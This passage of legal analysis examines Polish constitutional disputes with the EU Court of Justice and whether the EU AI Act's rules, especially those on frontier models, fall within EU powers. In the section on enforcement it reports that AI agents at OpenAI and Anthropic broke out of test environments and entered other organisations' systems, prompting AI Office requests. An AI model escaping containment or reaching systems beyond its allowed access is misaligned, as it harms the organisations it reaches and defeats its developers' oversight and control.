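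Polish critics are also badly placed to complain about courts that judge themselves. When the Tusk government's majority passed a bill to reform the tribunal, President Andrzej Duda sent it to the tribunal, which found it unconstitutional. Wojciech Sadurski, a Polish constitutional scholar, describes this in *The CJEU Versus the Constitutional Tribunal in Poland* (Verfassungsblog, 2025). He considers the part of the CJEU's judgment on primacy moot in Poland because, he says, the government has conceded the point and nobody takes the tribunal seriously.

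In Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026), Jakub Jaraczewski and Laurent Pech argue that if the tribunal is not a court, the Court of Justice should have said so first, instead of treating its rulings as serious judgments about the primacy of EU law. They suspect that about two-thirds of the Court of Justice's judgment is really addressed to proper constitutional courts, above all the German one.

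The Court of Justice's wording reaches beyond the Polish tribunal. It bars any "constitutional court or supreme court of a Member State" from refusing to follow EU law, whether because the EU exceeded its powers or because of constitutional identity. Germany's two newer forms of review rest on these same grounds. By that standard the German court's PSPP judgment broke EU law, even though that court is independent and had first consulted the Court of Justice. Only the finding about irregular appointments has no bearing on Germany.

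The judgment changes less for Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Its judges derive their power to review EU law from the Basic Law, so a ruling based on the treaties gives them no reason under German law to give it up.

The German government's position has changed more. If the German court refused again and the Commission sued, the government would now face a precedent directly against it, as well as the assurances it gave in 2021.

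### The daily penalties

Poland's defiance led to daily penalties in a separate case. On 14 July 2021, the same day as P 7/20, the vice-president of the Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend several newer rules on judges, and the effects of Disciplinary Chamber decisions that allowed the prosecution or arrest of judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Republic of Poland v European Commission* (2025) summarises the order. Poland did not comply, and at the end of October the Court imposed a penalty of €1 million a day. It reduced the rate from 21 April 2023.

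The Commission collected the money without Poland's cooperation by withholding it from EU funds owed to Poland. Six of these deductions came to about €320.2 million with interest, according to Agence Europe's *Polish justice reform, Poland ordered to pay €320.2 million*. Poland challenged them in the General Court and lost in February 2025. The judges held that Poland could not use the tribunal's case law to dispute the debt, as Lawyers Week's *The 2019 reform of the Polish judicial system* reports.

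In December 2023, at the request of the Prosecutor-General, the tribunal held that Article 279 cannot authorise penalties against Poland and that a single judge of the Court of Justice may not order interim measures against the country. Four judges dissented. According to the Polish Constitutional Tribunal's *A (periodic) penalty payment or a lump-sum payment imposed by the CJEU* (2023), the treaties provide for such penalties in Article 260, against states that ignore a final judgment, but do not mention penalties for ignoring a provisional order. This is a more conventional legal argument than those of 2021, although the phrase "any necessary interim measures" in Article 279 is broad enough to cover penalties. The ruling had no effect on the deductions.

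### The tribunal in 2026

The Sejm denied the tribunal's legitimacy in a March 2024 resolution, and the authorities have since ignored its rulings, according to Wahl's *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence* (2026). Parliament also cut the tribunal's budget. The tribunal declared the cuts unconstitutional, but by December 2025 its judges had gone unpaid for months, Polskie Radio reported.

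The government has been unable to replace the tribunal. Duda blocked two bills on it, and the coalition lacks the votes to amend the constitution. Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, who is also close to PiS, took office in August 2025 and has made clear he will not sign laws on the rule of law. In January 2026 Jaraczewski and Pech noted that the coalition had not yet filled vacant seats, and they expected most seats to be empty by February 2027. The Sejm could then elect a new majority, but the president swears in the judges and might refuse. Jaraczewski and Pech feared that Poland could end up with two sets of constitutional judges, each recognised by one political camp.

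The Commission can return to the Court of Justice and ask for a fine if Poland does not carry out the December 2025 judgment. A fine would punish the government for the president's resistance, even though the government agrees with the judgment. The Commission has also given up its other means of pressure by releasing the EU funds it had frozen.

The tribunal still matters in one way, because Nawrocki keeps sending it laws. If he refers a bill before signing it, the bill cannot take effect until the tribunal has ruled, whatever the government thinks of the ruling. *Przełomowy piątek w Pałacu Prezydenckim. Karol Nawrocki zdecydował w sprawie kluczowych ustaw* (Starużyk, 2026) reports that he did this with a windfall tax on fuel companies on 24 July 2026. If he signs first and refers afterwards, the law applies in the meantime. He did this in August with a law on a register of pledges (Rzeczpospolita,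 *Karol Nawrocki podpisał cztery ustawy. Jedna trafi do Trybunału Konstytucyjnego*, 2026) and in October with a law connected with fuel prices.

### What a president can block

Nawrocki can also veto the Polish statutes that put EU regulations into practice, and he needs no legal argument about EU law to do so. The governing coalition does not have the votes to override him. In his first six months he vetoed 23 laws, more than Duda did in ten years.

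In January 2026 Poland's president vetoed the bill to implement the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation on online platforms. He objected to a procedure for reporting and removing illegal content, and said that "the state should guarantee freedom, not regulate it." Zuzanna Nowicka and Aleksandra Wójtowicz reply in Verfassungsblog's *Lost in Translation* (2026) that the bill covered only content that Polish law already prohibits, and that it let users appeal against removals. He had also blocked the bill to implement the EU's rules on crypto-assets.

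The Digital Services Act is a regulation, so it applies in Poland despite the veto, and the Commission still supervises the largest platforms. But Poland has no authority with full powers to take complaints or certify the bodies that settle disputes out of court. A Polish user whose account a platform wrongly blocks may have to sue, and one organisation spent years in court against Facebook for removing its educational material. The veto also stopped a faster procedure for blocking images of child sexual abuse. Under the Tusk government, the veto has probably had more practical effect on people in Poland than the tribunal's treaty rulings, which the government disregards.

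The president treated artificial intelligence differently. The Sejm's act on AI systems dates from 3 July 2026. Nawrocki signed it on 24 July and drew attention to security, according to Money.pl's *Jest podpis pod ustawą. Nawrocki zwrócił uwagę na bezpieczeństwo* (2026). The official journal, Dziennik Ustaw, published it on 27 July as *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026).

The act creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, which supervises the market for AI systems and serves as Poland's contact point under the AI Act. The commission has a chair, two deputies and four members named by the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecommunications. A company can pay 150 złoty (about €35) for a binding opinion on how the rules apply to its plans. If the commission doesn't issue the opinion within 30 days, or 60 in complicated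 cases, the company's own reading counts as approved. The act doesn't cover national defence or the work of the intelligence services.

The Polish commission could start work in November 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), about 15 months after the EU's deadline for naming national authorities. A veto would have prolonged that delay and left people in Poland without a national regulator to complain to. It would have had little effect on the rules for frontier models, which the European Commission enforces.

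Nawrocki signed the AI act without first sending it to the tribunal, and the only bill he referred that day was on the fuel tax. He referred signed laws in August and October, but they were on other subjects, and there is no sign that he has since challenged any part of the AI act. He still could, because the president may refer a law after signing it. Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent podpisał ustawę, ale skieruje ją do TK* (2026) explains that such a referral does not suspend the law.

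## Did the EU have the power to pass the AI Act?

The EU regulates products that its treaties do not mention, such as toys and mobile phones. The treaties do not mention artificial intelligence either, so the legislators had to base the AI Act on articles with a wider purpose. They chose Articles 114 and 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets them harmonise national laws, which means replacing differing national rules with a common one, to improve the internal market. Article 16 lets them make rules on personal data. If the Act goes further than these articles allow, the EU acted outside its powers.

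### What each article supports

Article 16 is the legal basis for very little of the Act. Recital 3, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles, limits it to the rules on three police uses of AI: identifying people remotely by biometric features such as their faces, assessing the risk a person poses, and sorting people by biometric data. Every other rule, including those for general-purpose models, is based on Article 114. The European Union based the July 2026 amendment on Article 114 alone.

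Lawyers for the Council examined the choice of legal basis in 2022, when the Act was still a draft. According to Statewatch's *Council Legal Service says police cooperation legal basis "is not justified"*, they rejected Article 87, on police cooperation, because the draft regulated products that police forces happened to use. They considered Article 16 necessary because the limits on biometric data protect personal data, an aim with the same weight as the draft's other aims.

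This division matters in Denmark, which has an opt-out from EU police and justice law. The Act's police rules under Article 16 do not bind Denmark, so a Danish court that objected to them would not need to block them.

### The test for an internal-market law

In 1998 the EU banned almost all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products, relying on the predecessor of Article 114. Germany sued, and on 5 October 2000 the Court of Justice annulled the directive because the EU lacked the power to pass it, according to the court's press release, *Judgments of the Court in Cases C-376/98 and C-74/99* (2000). The court had never before annulled a directive for exceeding the power to harmonise, according to *Case C-380/03, Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament and Council* (2007), an article on the sequel to the case.

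In the ruling, known as *Tobacco Advertising*, the judges held that the treaty gives the EU no general power to regulate the market. A law under this article must genuinely aim to improve how the market works. Differences between national laws that might in theory hinder trade are not enough, because courts would then have almost nothing to review. The EU may legislate before any obstacle exists, but only if obstacles are likely and the law is designed to prevent them.

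The Court found that a ban on tobacco advertisements in the press could have protected trade, but a ban on advertisements on posters, parasols and café ashtrays could not. Newspapers cross borders, and several countries were tightening their advertising laws. The directive also let each state impose stricter rules, so a magazine that complied with it still had no guaranteed access to newsstands in other countries. The EU passed a narrower ban in 2003, and the Court upheld it in 2006.

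Several later challenges to Article 114 laws failed, and the rulings showed how much room the article leaves:

- In *ENISA* (2006), the United Kingdom argued that setting up an EU agency to advise on network security harmonised nothing. The Court held that the legislators may create a body to support harmonisation if its tasks are closely linked to the harmonised laws.
- In *Vodafone* (2010), mobile operators attacked EU caps on roaming charges. The Court accepted that public anger about the charges made national price controls likely, and that uncoordinated controls would distort the market.
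- In *Philip Morris* (2016), the Court upheld a ban on cigarettes with flavours such as menthol. Some states had already acted against flavours and others had not. A ban could count as harmonisation because cigarettes that met the common rules could circulate freely.

The 2014 ruling on short selling bears most directly on enforcement. Short selling is selling shares one does not own in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. After the financial crisis, an EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, restrict the practice in an emergency. The CJEU's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12* (2013) argued that this went beyond harmonisation. The CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014) rejected that view, holding that measures under Article 114 need not address only member states and that the EU may empower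 a body to issue decisions to individual firms.

### Was there a patchwork to prevent?

The AI Act offers little evidence of diverging national laws. Recital 3 says that "certain Member States have already explored" national rules on trustworthy and safe AI, and that differing rules might fragment the market. It does not name the states or describe their plans. It also refers to AI systems, whereas the rules for general-purpose models were added after the Commission's first draft.

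A brief recital is enough to meet the formal requirement to give reasons for a law. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marusvić cites *Inuit II* (2015), a case about the EU's ban on seal products. The Court held that a preamble need only describe the general situation behind a law and need not identify the states whose rules caused the problem.

The EU's case is stronger than the recital suggests. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* describes a fear that governments would pass their own AI rules to calm public concern, which is roughly the situation the Court accepted in *Vodafone*. Suppose a company in Madrid sells software that ranks job applicants. If Germany required an outside audit, France required a licence and Austria banned the use of certain data, the company would need a different product for each country.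 A country that explores a law isn't necessarily likely to pass it, but Italy has since adopted its own AI law, which makes the fear look reasonable. Italy's law is only supporting evidence, because the Court judges an EU law on the facts at the time it was adopted.

The Act also lets systems that meet its requirements cross borders, because under recital 1 states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. The Court of Justice annulled the tobacco directive partly because it lacked such a guarantee.

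Some provisions look more like the bans on parasol and ashtray advertising in *Tobacco Advertising*. For example, before a town hall uses certain high-risk systems, it must assess their effect on fundamental rights. It is hard to see how this helps anybody sell software abroad. The legislators could reply that buyers in every country now face similar conditions, and *Tobacco Advertising* allows supporting rules that stop people from getting round the main ones. This argument is stronger for the ban on social scoring, which covers the sale of such systems as well as their use, than for an assessment that a public body carries out for itself.

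The ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images has an unusually weak market justification. In the recitals that introduce it, the legislators described sexual violence, harm to children and the need for clarity about providers' obligations, but did not mention diverging national laws. A court could still find a market reason itself, because such tools are sold online across borders and governments were under pressure to act against them.

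### Can safety or fundamental rights be the main aim?

Marusvić reads *Tobacco Advertising* as forbidding the use of Article 114 when a law's real purpose is something else and harmonisation is only incidental. The legislators put the market first in recital 3 of the Act, but in recital 6 they called it "vital" that AI develop in line with EU values and fundamental rights. If protecting those rights is the core aim, Marusvić argues, the Act may have the wrong legal basis. Marusvić finds the basis most doubtful for rules on policing, courts, education and critical infrastructure, but ultimately defends the Act as building a market that is regulated from the start.

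The ruling allows more than that reading suggests. The Court held that once a law meets the conditions for harmonisation, the legislators may rely on the article even if public health is "a decisive factor" in their choices. It did not require them to prove that they cared more about trade than health. Article 114 also requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection in its proposals on health, safety, the environment and consumers.

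Safety fits Article 114 easily. Fundamental rights fit a little less well, because the article's list does not include them and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, by its own terms, gives the EU no new powers. A law that protected rights without removing any obstacle to trade would need another legal basis. But most of the AI Act's duties apply to products that companies sell, and a ban on discriminatory hiring software is a product rule, like a ban on flammable toys.

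Hungary has raised a similar objection to the European Media Freedom Act, which protects journalists and the independence of public broadcasters and also rests on Article 114. In July 2024 it asked the Court of Justice to annul the law. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024), Hungary argues that the law's true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, that differences between national rules do not by themselves justify using Article 114, and that the law intrudes on national security. The case was still pending in January 2026, when Liberties, a civil liberties group, submitted its views in *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). Liberties supports the law and notes in *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges* that no other EU country has taken Hungary's position.

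A ruling for Hungary in its case against the media law would encourage legal challenges to the AI Act's provisions for public bodies. It would matter less for the rest of the Act, which sets technical requirements for goods and services in trade, while much of the media law concerns how editors and governments behave. A ruling against Hungary would defeat most of the objection that the EU lacked the power to pass the AI Act.

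### The national rules that the Act displaces

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, argues that the Act's largest effect, which most discussion misses, is to close almost the whole field of AI to national legislators. Because the Act itself imposes duties on only a fraction of AI systems, its effect on most of them is deregulatory.

The Act requires a company that sells a chatbot as a companion for lonely adults to make clear that users are talking to a machine. It also forbids harmful manipulation, but generally adds little else. If a national parliament required a licence for such chatbots, or limited them to two hours a day, the company could argue that the Act rules this out. Laws that apply to all products alike, such as rules on misleading sales, would be easier to defend.

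The Act lets member states adopt rules on AI at work that favour employees, and stricter limits on remote biometric identification. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the duty on public bodies to assess fundamental rights also sets only a minimum, so national authorities may examine a system more rigorously before using it. But Gill-Pedro regards the duties of companies that provide high-risk systems as fully harmonised.

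This displacement of national law can both help and hurt a complaint about EU powers. Before the Court of Justice, it favours the Act, because the tobacco directive failed partly for letting states add their own restrictions, which the AI Act mostly does not. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* treats preventing fragmentation, which is what Article 114 is for, as the Act's real purpose, and its argument is expressly "not a critique of harmonization".

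To a national constitutional court, the same fact makes the Act look like a bigger transfer of power, because the national parliament can no longer regulate things that the EU has chosen not to regulate. But that loss comes from the treaties that parliament approved. The internal market is a shared power, and Article 2 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets states legislate in a shared field only where the EU has not. The complaint therefore has to be that the EU used its power excessively, by closing a whole field to national law to deal with a few dangerous uses. The EU's answer is that any part left open could end up with 27 different sets of rules.

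### Could the states have done it themselves?

Where the EU and its member states share power, the principle of subsidiarity in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union allows the EU to act only if the states cannot achieve the aim well enough and the EU can do it better. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law on this ground. Each country has two votes, and if a third of the votes are against the draft, the Commission must reconsider it. For drafts on police and criminal justice, a quarter is enough.

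Parliaments reached that threshold over the right to strike in 2012, a European prosecutor in 2013 and workers posted abroad in 2016, but not over the AI Act. After a law passes, a national parliament can also have its government bring a subsidiarity action in the Court of Justice. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can compel the Bundestag to do so, and no such action against the AI Act is known.

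A subsidiarity challenge would probably have failed anyway. When the Act passed, the Court had never annulled a law for breach of subsidiarity. In a companion case to *Philip Morris*, Poland objected that menthol cigarettes mattered in only a few countries. The Court replied that the test is whether the EU can better achieve the aim because of the scale or effects of the action, whatever the situation of any one state.

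The argument for EU action is strong for general-purpose models. Developers release one model across the EU, and it would make little sense for 27 national authorities to test it separately when specialists are scarce. The argument is weaker for AI used by a school or a town hall, whose choices mostly affect people nearby.

### Who may change the rules later

The Commission can use delegated acts to change parts of the AI Act, including the computing threshold for frontier models. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union permits this only for "non-essential" elements. The Court of Justice treats political choices as essential, so only the legislators may make them.

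The threshold probably passes, because the legislators defined the class by its capabilities and the number is only a way of estimating them. If the Commission raised the figure a hundredfold because training had become cheaper, it would keep the definition up to date, but if it lowered the figure until the class included models with no unusual capabilities, it would rewrite the definition, and a provider could ask the EU courts to annul the change.

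The July amendment also lets the Commission limit certain duties for AI in regulated products where other EU law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the products and duties, and may not reduce the level of protection. The equivalence condition gives it less discretion than it has under the threshold power.

A separate rule, from *Meroni* (1958), limits transfers of power to outside bodies. The authority that ran the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had left the running of a scrap metal levy scheme to two bodies set up under Belgian private law. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate only powers that it has itself, and that these must be clearly defined executive powers that courts can review, never a wide discretion to make policy.

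In the ESMA case, the United Kingdom relied on *Meroni* and lost. The judges found ESMA's powers precisely delimited because it could act only against a cross-border threat that national authorities had not dealt with adequately, had to consult other bodies and had to review its measures at least every three months. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) concludes that the ruling made the *Meroni* doctrine more flexible.

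*Meroni* hardly applies to the AI Office, which is a department of the Commission without legal personality, so the Commission is legally the one that requests documents from providers and fines them. The closest thing to a *Meroni* problem is the technical standards for high-risk systems, which private standards bodies write. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the Act. But companies may show compliance in other ways, and the presumption applies only once the Commission has published a reference to the standards.

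The ESMA ruling supports the Commission's powers over general-purpose models less fully than it first appears to, because ESMA's power was temporary and a last resort, while the Commission's is permanent and exclusive. A critic could say that the Commission's power replaces national enforcement instead of harmonising it. The legislators would answer that a single supervisor is the surest way to apply a common rule uniformly, and that the judges in the ESMA case relied on the limits on ESMA's power mainly to answer the *Meroni* objection, which does not arise here.

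### The German conditions, one by one

A complaint must meet all three conditions of the *Honeywell* test.

The first is that the Court of Justice has had the chance to rule on the disputed act. It has not had that chance with the AI Act so far, because the known references concern what the act means and none challenges its validity. The first reference came from a Sofia court in November 2024, in a dispute between the phone company Yettel and a customer over charges for ending a contract. The judge's 17 questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), include whether the customer may learn how an algorithm calculated the bills and whether a court may demand its source code. The same court later sent a second reference in the dispute, which the Court of Justice found manifestly inadmissible for lack of information, according to the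 CJEU's *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 December 2025* (2026).

In May 2026, Smith knew of two references to the EU Court of Justice about the AI Act, both on Article 86, which gives a right to an explanation of certain decisions (*First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, 2026). In the second, C-245/25, the national judge also asked whether a court may refer questions about provisions that do not yet apply (EU Law Radar). MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports a third reference, on whether software that reconstructs road accidents is high-risk.

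No government is known to have sued to annul the Act, and the two-month deadline has passed for both the original Act and the July amendment. A national court can still ask the EU Court of Justice at any time whether the Act is valid. A provider that the Commission fines could also argue in the EU courts that the underlying rule is invalid. That route became realistic only recently, because the AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

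This condition blocks a refusal for now, but a single reference would remove the obstacle. The German court could make that reference itself.

The complaint probably fails the second condition, which requires a manifest breach. The Court of Justice would almost certainly uphold the Act under the cases from *Tobacco Advertising* onwards. The German judges could hardly call that ruling incomprehensible if it applied a 26-year-old test in the usual way, especially as the same Senate accepted Article 114 in the Banking Union case.

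A complainant's best argument would be the PSPP judgment's objection to accepting a stated aim without scrutiny. If the Court of Justice upheld the AI Act merely by repeating recital 3, a complainant could object that the legislators only had to mention the market to gain control of AI policy. But the Act's effects on the market are easy to see, which weakens the comparison. The argument is stronger against the assessments by public bodies or the ban on sexual images than against the product rules, though those two provisions also have a defensible market reason.

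The complaint is most likely to meet the third condition, a structurally significant shift of power. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* supplies the argument that the Act takes almost the whole field of AI systems from the member states, and that this field reaches into schools, workplaces and courts. But the member states keep their powers over those subjects. A German state can still decide that its teachers will grade final exams without AI, because the Act doesn't require anyone to use AI. It would have a harder time forbidding private schools from using a grading system that complies with the Act.

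The German court usually asks whether the EU would have needed a treaty amendment to act as it did. That test helps a complainant less, because the EU might have had another basis for the Act. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council act unanimously, with the European Parliament's consent, where the treaties set an objective but give no specific power to reach it. The Advocate General in the ESMA case thought Article 352 was the proper basis for the agency's emergency powers. But in its Lisbon judgment the German court ruled that Germany may agree to a measure under Article 352 only after the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, have passed a statute. A complainant could therefore argue that by using Article 114, the EU avoided a vote in the German parliament and a possible veto by any member government.

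## Which frontier-model rules come closest to the limit of EU power?

Rules that apply before a frontier model is released come closest to the limit, because Article 114 is a power over the internal market and so suits rules about things that companies sell. A model can cause harm before anyone can buy it. Thieves can steal its weights during training, an agent running on it can break out of a test, and the developer can use it internally long before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before the public could try it.

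### When the Act starts to apply to a model

Under Article 2, the Act binds providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. Article 3, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, defines this as making a model available there for the first time, by supplying it for distribution or use in the course of business, paid or free. The Act also covers companies that put AI systems into service, which includes supplying a system for their own use in the EU, but Article 2 does not extend this rule to models. Read literally, the Act does not yet cover a model that its developer trains and keeps in-house.

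Two exclusions support that reading. Article 2(6), which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, exempts models and systems that a developer creates and uses only for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic system on patients, so the phrase does not obviously cover accidents.

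Other provisions suggest that duties begin earlier. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, and it usually knows this when it plans the training run. The Commission tells providers to notify it when they know they are developing such a model. Article 55 lists development, alongside sale and use, as a source of the risks that providers must assess.

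Recital 97, also in Mishcon de Reya's edition, supports both sides. Under its general rule, the duties should not apply to a model that its developer uses purely internally, as long as the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It adds that frontier models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it also excludes models used only for research before their release.

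These provisions are consistent if the early duties apply only to models that the developer intends to sell in the EU. Suppose a Californian company starts a large training run in January, uses the model internally from April and offers it to European customers in October. It would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks before October, because it plans to offer the model in Europe. If the company never offers the model there, the duties would not apply.

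The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a model's systemic-risk duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 describes when internal use is exempt, and the Commission has concluded that all other internal use amounts to placing on the market. But under Article 3, a model must be supplied to be placed on the market, and the Court of Justice has held since *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from an article.

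### The first test

The AI Office headed its requests of 24 August 2026 "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, frontier developers received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said some developers received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them.

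The Commission's questions covered security, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of models after release. One security question concerned laboratories as much as products: the Commission asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and got into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026)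 cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official said the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model had escaped and had "an impact on the EU market". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks and the Commission's comparison of such an incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

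The comparison does not help the Commission's case. The EU based its rules on keeping genetically modified microbes inside laboratories on its power over the environment. It used its internal-market power for the directive on releasing modified organisms and putting them on sale. The treaties give the EU no equivalent power over AI laboratories.

The official's test also changes what triggers the Act. An agent that breaks into a company's servers affects the market even though nobody has supplied a model to anyone. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that its application to unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". He pointed to EU product liability law, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will, but he doubted whether it should be enough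 for an AI company to say that it had not wanted the accident.

Bloomberg's sources offered another theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This theory is closer to the Act, because Article 55 requires an assessment of risks from development. It is strongest against a developer that later sold the same model in the EU, since the Commission could then treat the poor assessment as a defect in how the company prepared its product. The Commission already seems to apply a similar theory. Soares reports that it believes OpenAI broke the Act's reporting duty by not submitting a report on another testing incident in May.

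### Duties on models that nobody in the EU can buy

If the Commission fined a developer for how it handled a model that it never offered in Europe, the developer would object that the Act did not apply. Someone bringing a constitutional complaint would add that the EU treaties do not allow the Act to apply, because a model that is not offered in Europe is not part of the European market.

EU market rules can sometimes cover products that are not meant for sale in the EU. In *British American Tobacco* (2002), the Court of Justice upheld EU limits on tar even for cigarettes made in the EU only for export, because they might have come back illegally and undermined the rules for those on sale. A similar argument supports a duty to guard the weights of unreleased AI models. If criminals stole the weights, copies could circulate in the EU without the safeguards that the Act demands, so the duty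 protects the market for lawful models. The argument is weaker for an agent that breaks into a server, because the harm does not come from a product in circulation.

The EU's legal case would be weaker still for rules on how developers run their tests. Harshvardhan Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out which safeguards they could demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer has fixed its safety problems. His reason was that a developer whose model the Commission restricts can say that it has already switched to another one. But an order about a test network would regulate research practice, and the treaties have different rules for research than for the market. Under Article 4(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU may run research programmes, but this must not prevent the member states from pursuing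 their own research policies.

Internal use is harder to classify than testing. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argues that the Act covers it in most cases. Employees use a system built on the model, with tools and permissions, rather than the bare weights, and recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system that it puts into service. On this view, Article 2(8) exempts research and testing only until the company begins to use the system, and Article 2(6) exempts a system only if research is its sole purpose. Neither exemption would cover a company that uses one model both to review contracts and to help train the next model.

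Much of this depends on where the employees are. The rule covers putting a system into service for one's own use only if that use is in the EU, so it does not apply to a laboratory that confines a model to its staff in San Francisco. Pistillo also relies on Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it. That could cover software that an internal model writes for European customers, but Article 2(1)(c) applies to systems, while the Article 55 duties apply to models.

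Pistillo accepts that the question is open, and notes that California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU's legislators could have included a similar requirement in the articles but did not, which makes a broad reading harder to defend in court. The omission does not settle what they meant, because Recital 97 suggests that they wanted frontier models covered broadly.

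The objection concerns only how strictly the Commission applies the Act when a model is being prepared for European customers. If the model stays in the laboratory, the objection is to an interpretation of the Act, and it becomes an objection to EU power if the Court of Justice adopts that interpretation.

### Access to weights and infrastructure

Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may ask for access to a model through an application programming interface (which lets software send requests to the model) or through further technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention weights or the servers that host a model, which the Commission added in its Implementing Regulation of July 2026.

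Developers would be the first to object, because a leaked copy of the weights could give a competitor the result of a very expensive training run. They could argue that the Commission gave itself more power than the legislators had granted. The Commission would reply that weights are an obvious example of "further appropriate technical means", and that it cannot check for hidden capabilities by sending a model questions from outside. The Commission also attached safeguards. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and follow security protocols, the Commission must review their links with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may challenge their independence.

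This dispute is about the Implementing Regulation or one overly broad access decision. It is a poor basis for claiming that the EU took power from the member states, since no state was evaluating the weights of frontier models before the Act. A company that complains about its trade secrets is invoking its own rights, and because EU law fully determines the matter, even a German court would apply the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

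The complaint becomes more serious if the model is unreleased. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission's powers include evaluation before release. But if the Act does not yet cover the model, there is no compliance to evaluate, and a demand for its weights has the same weakness as a fine. A government could also object if the servers hold models it uses for defence, but that objection concerns national security, not the market.

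### Blocking a model before proving a breach

A developer would have the most conventional legal argument discussed here if the Commission stopped its launch with an interim measure under the Implementing Regulation. Article 291 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Commission to adopt implementing acts, but the Court of Justice has held that these may not supplement or amend the law they implement. A power to impose a ban looks like a supplement. None of the Regulation's recitals explains this power, and the closest is a remark that opening proceedings does not affect the Commission's ability to "request measures" beforehand.

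The omission is more noticeable in comparison with the Digital Services Act, which also allows interim measures on a prima facie finding, in similar words. In that case, the legislators wrote the power into the act itself, required proceedings and made the measures apply for a specified period. Article 5 of the AI Regulation sets no such period.

The Commission can rely on a precedent from competition law. In *Camera Care* (1980), a British shop complained that the camera maker Hasselblad had cut off its supplies. The regulation then in force did not mention interim measures, and the Commission thought it could not order any. The Court of Justice held that it could, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and open to challenge in court. Article 93 makes the AI case easier because it already lets the Commission ask a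 provider to restrict or withdraw a model. However, the legislators left interim measures out even though they could have followed the Digital Services Act, which provides for them, and this weakens the Commission's case.

A developer has a fair chance of persuading the EU courts to annul such an interim ban, but would have much less chance before a national constitutional court. The German test is whether power has moved from the member states to the EU, whereas the interim ban moves power from the EU's legislators to the Commission. The ban also concerns the sale of a product in the EU, which is the part of the Act that Article 114 supports best. A voter could hardly argue that parliament consented to final bans but not to provisional ones imposed shortly before them.

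### Deciding which models count

The Commission can designate a model below the computing threshold as a frontier model, and it can move the threshold. A smaller developer that suddenly had to meet the Article 55 duties would object, and so might an open-source developer that lost its exemptions.

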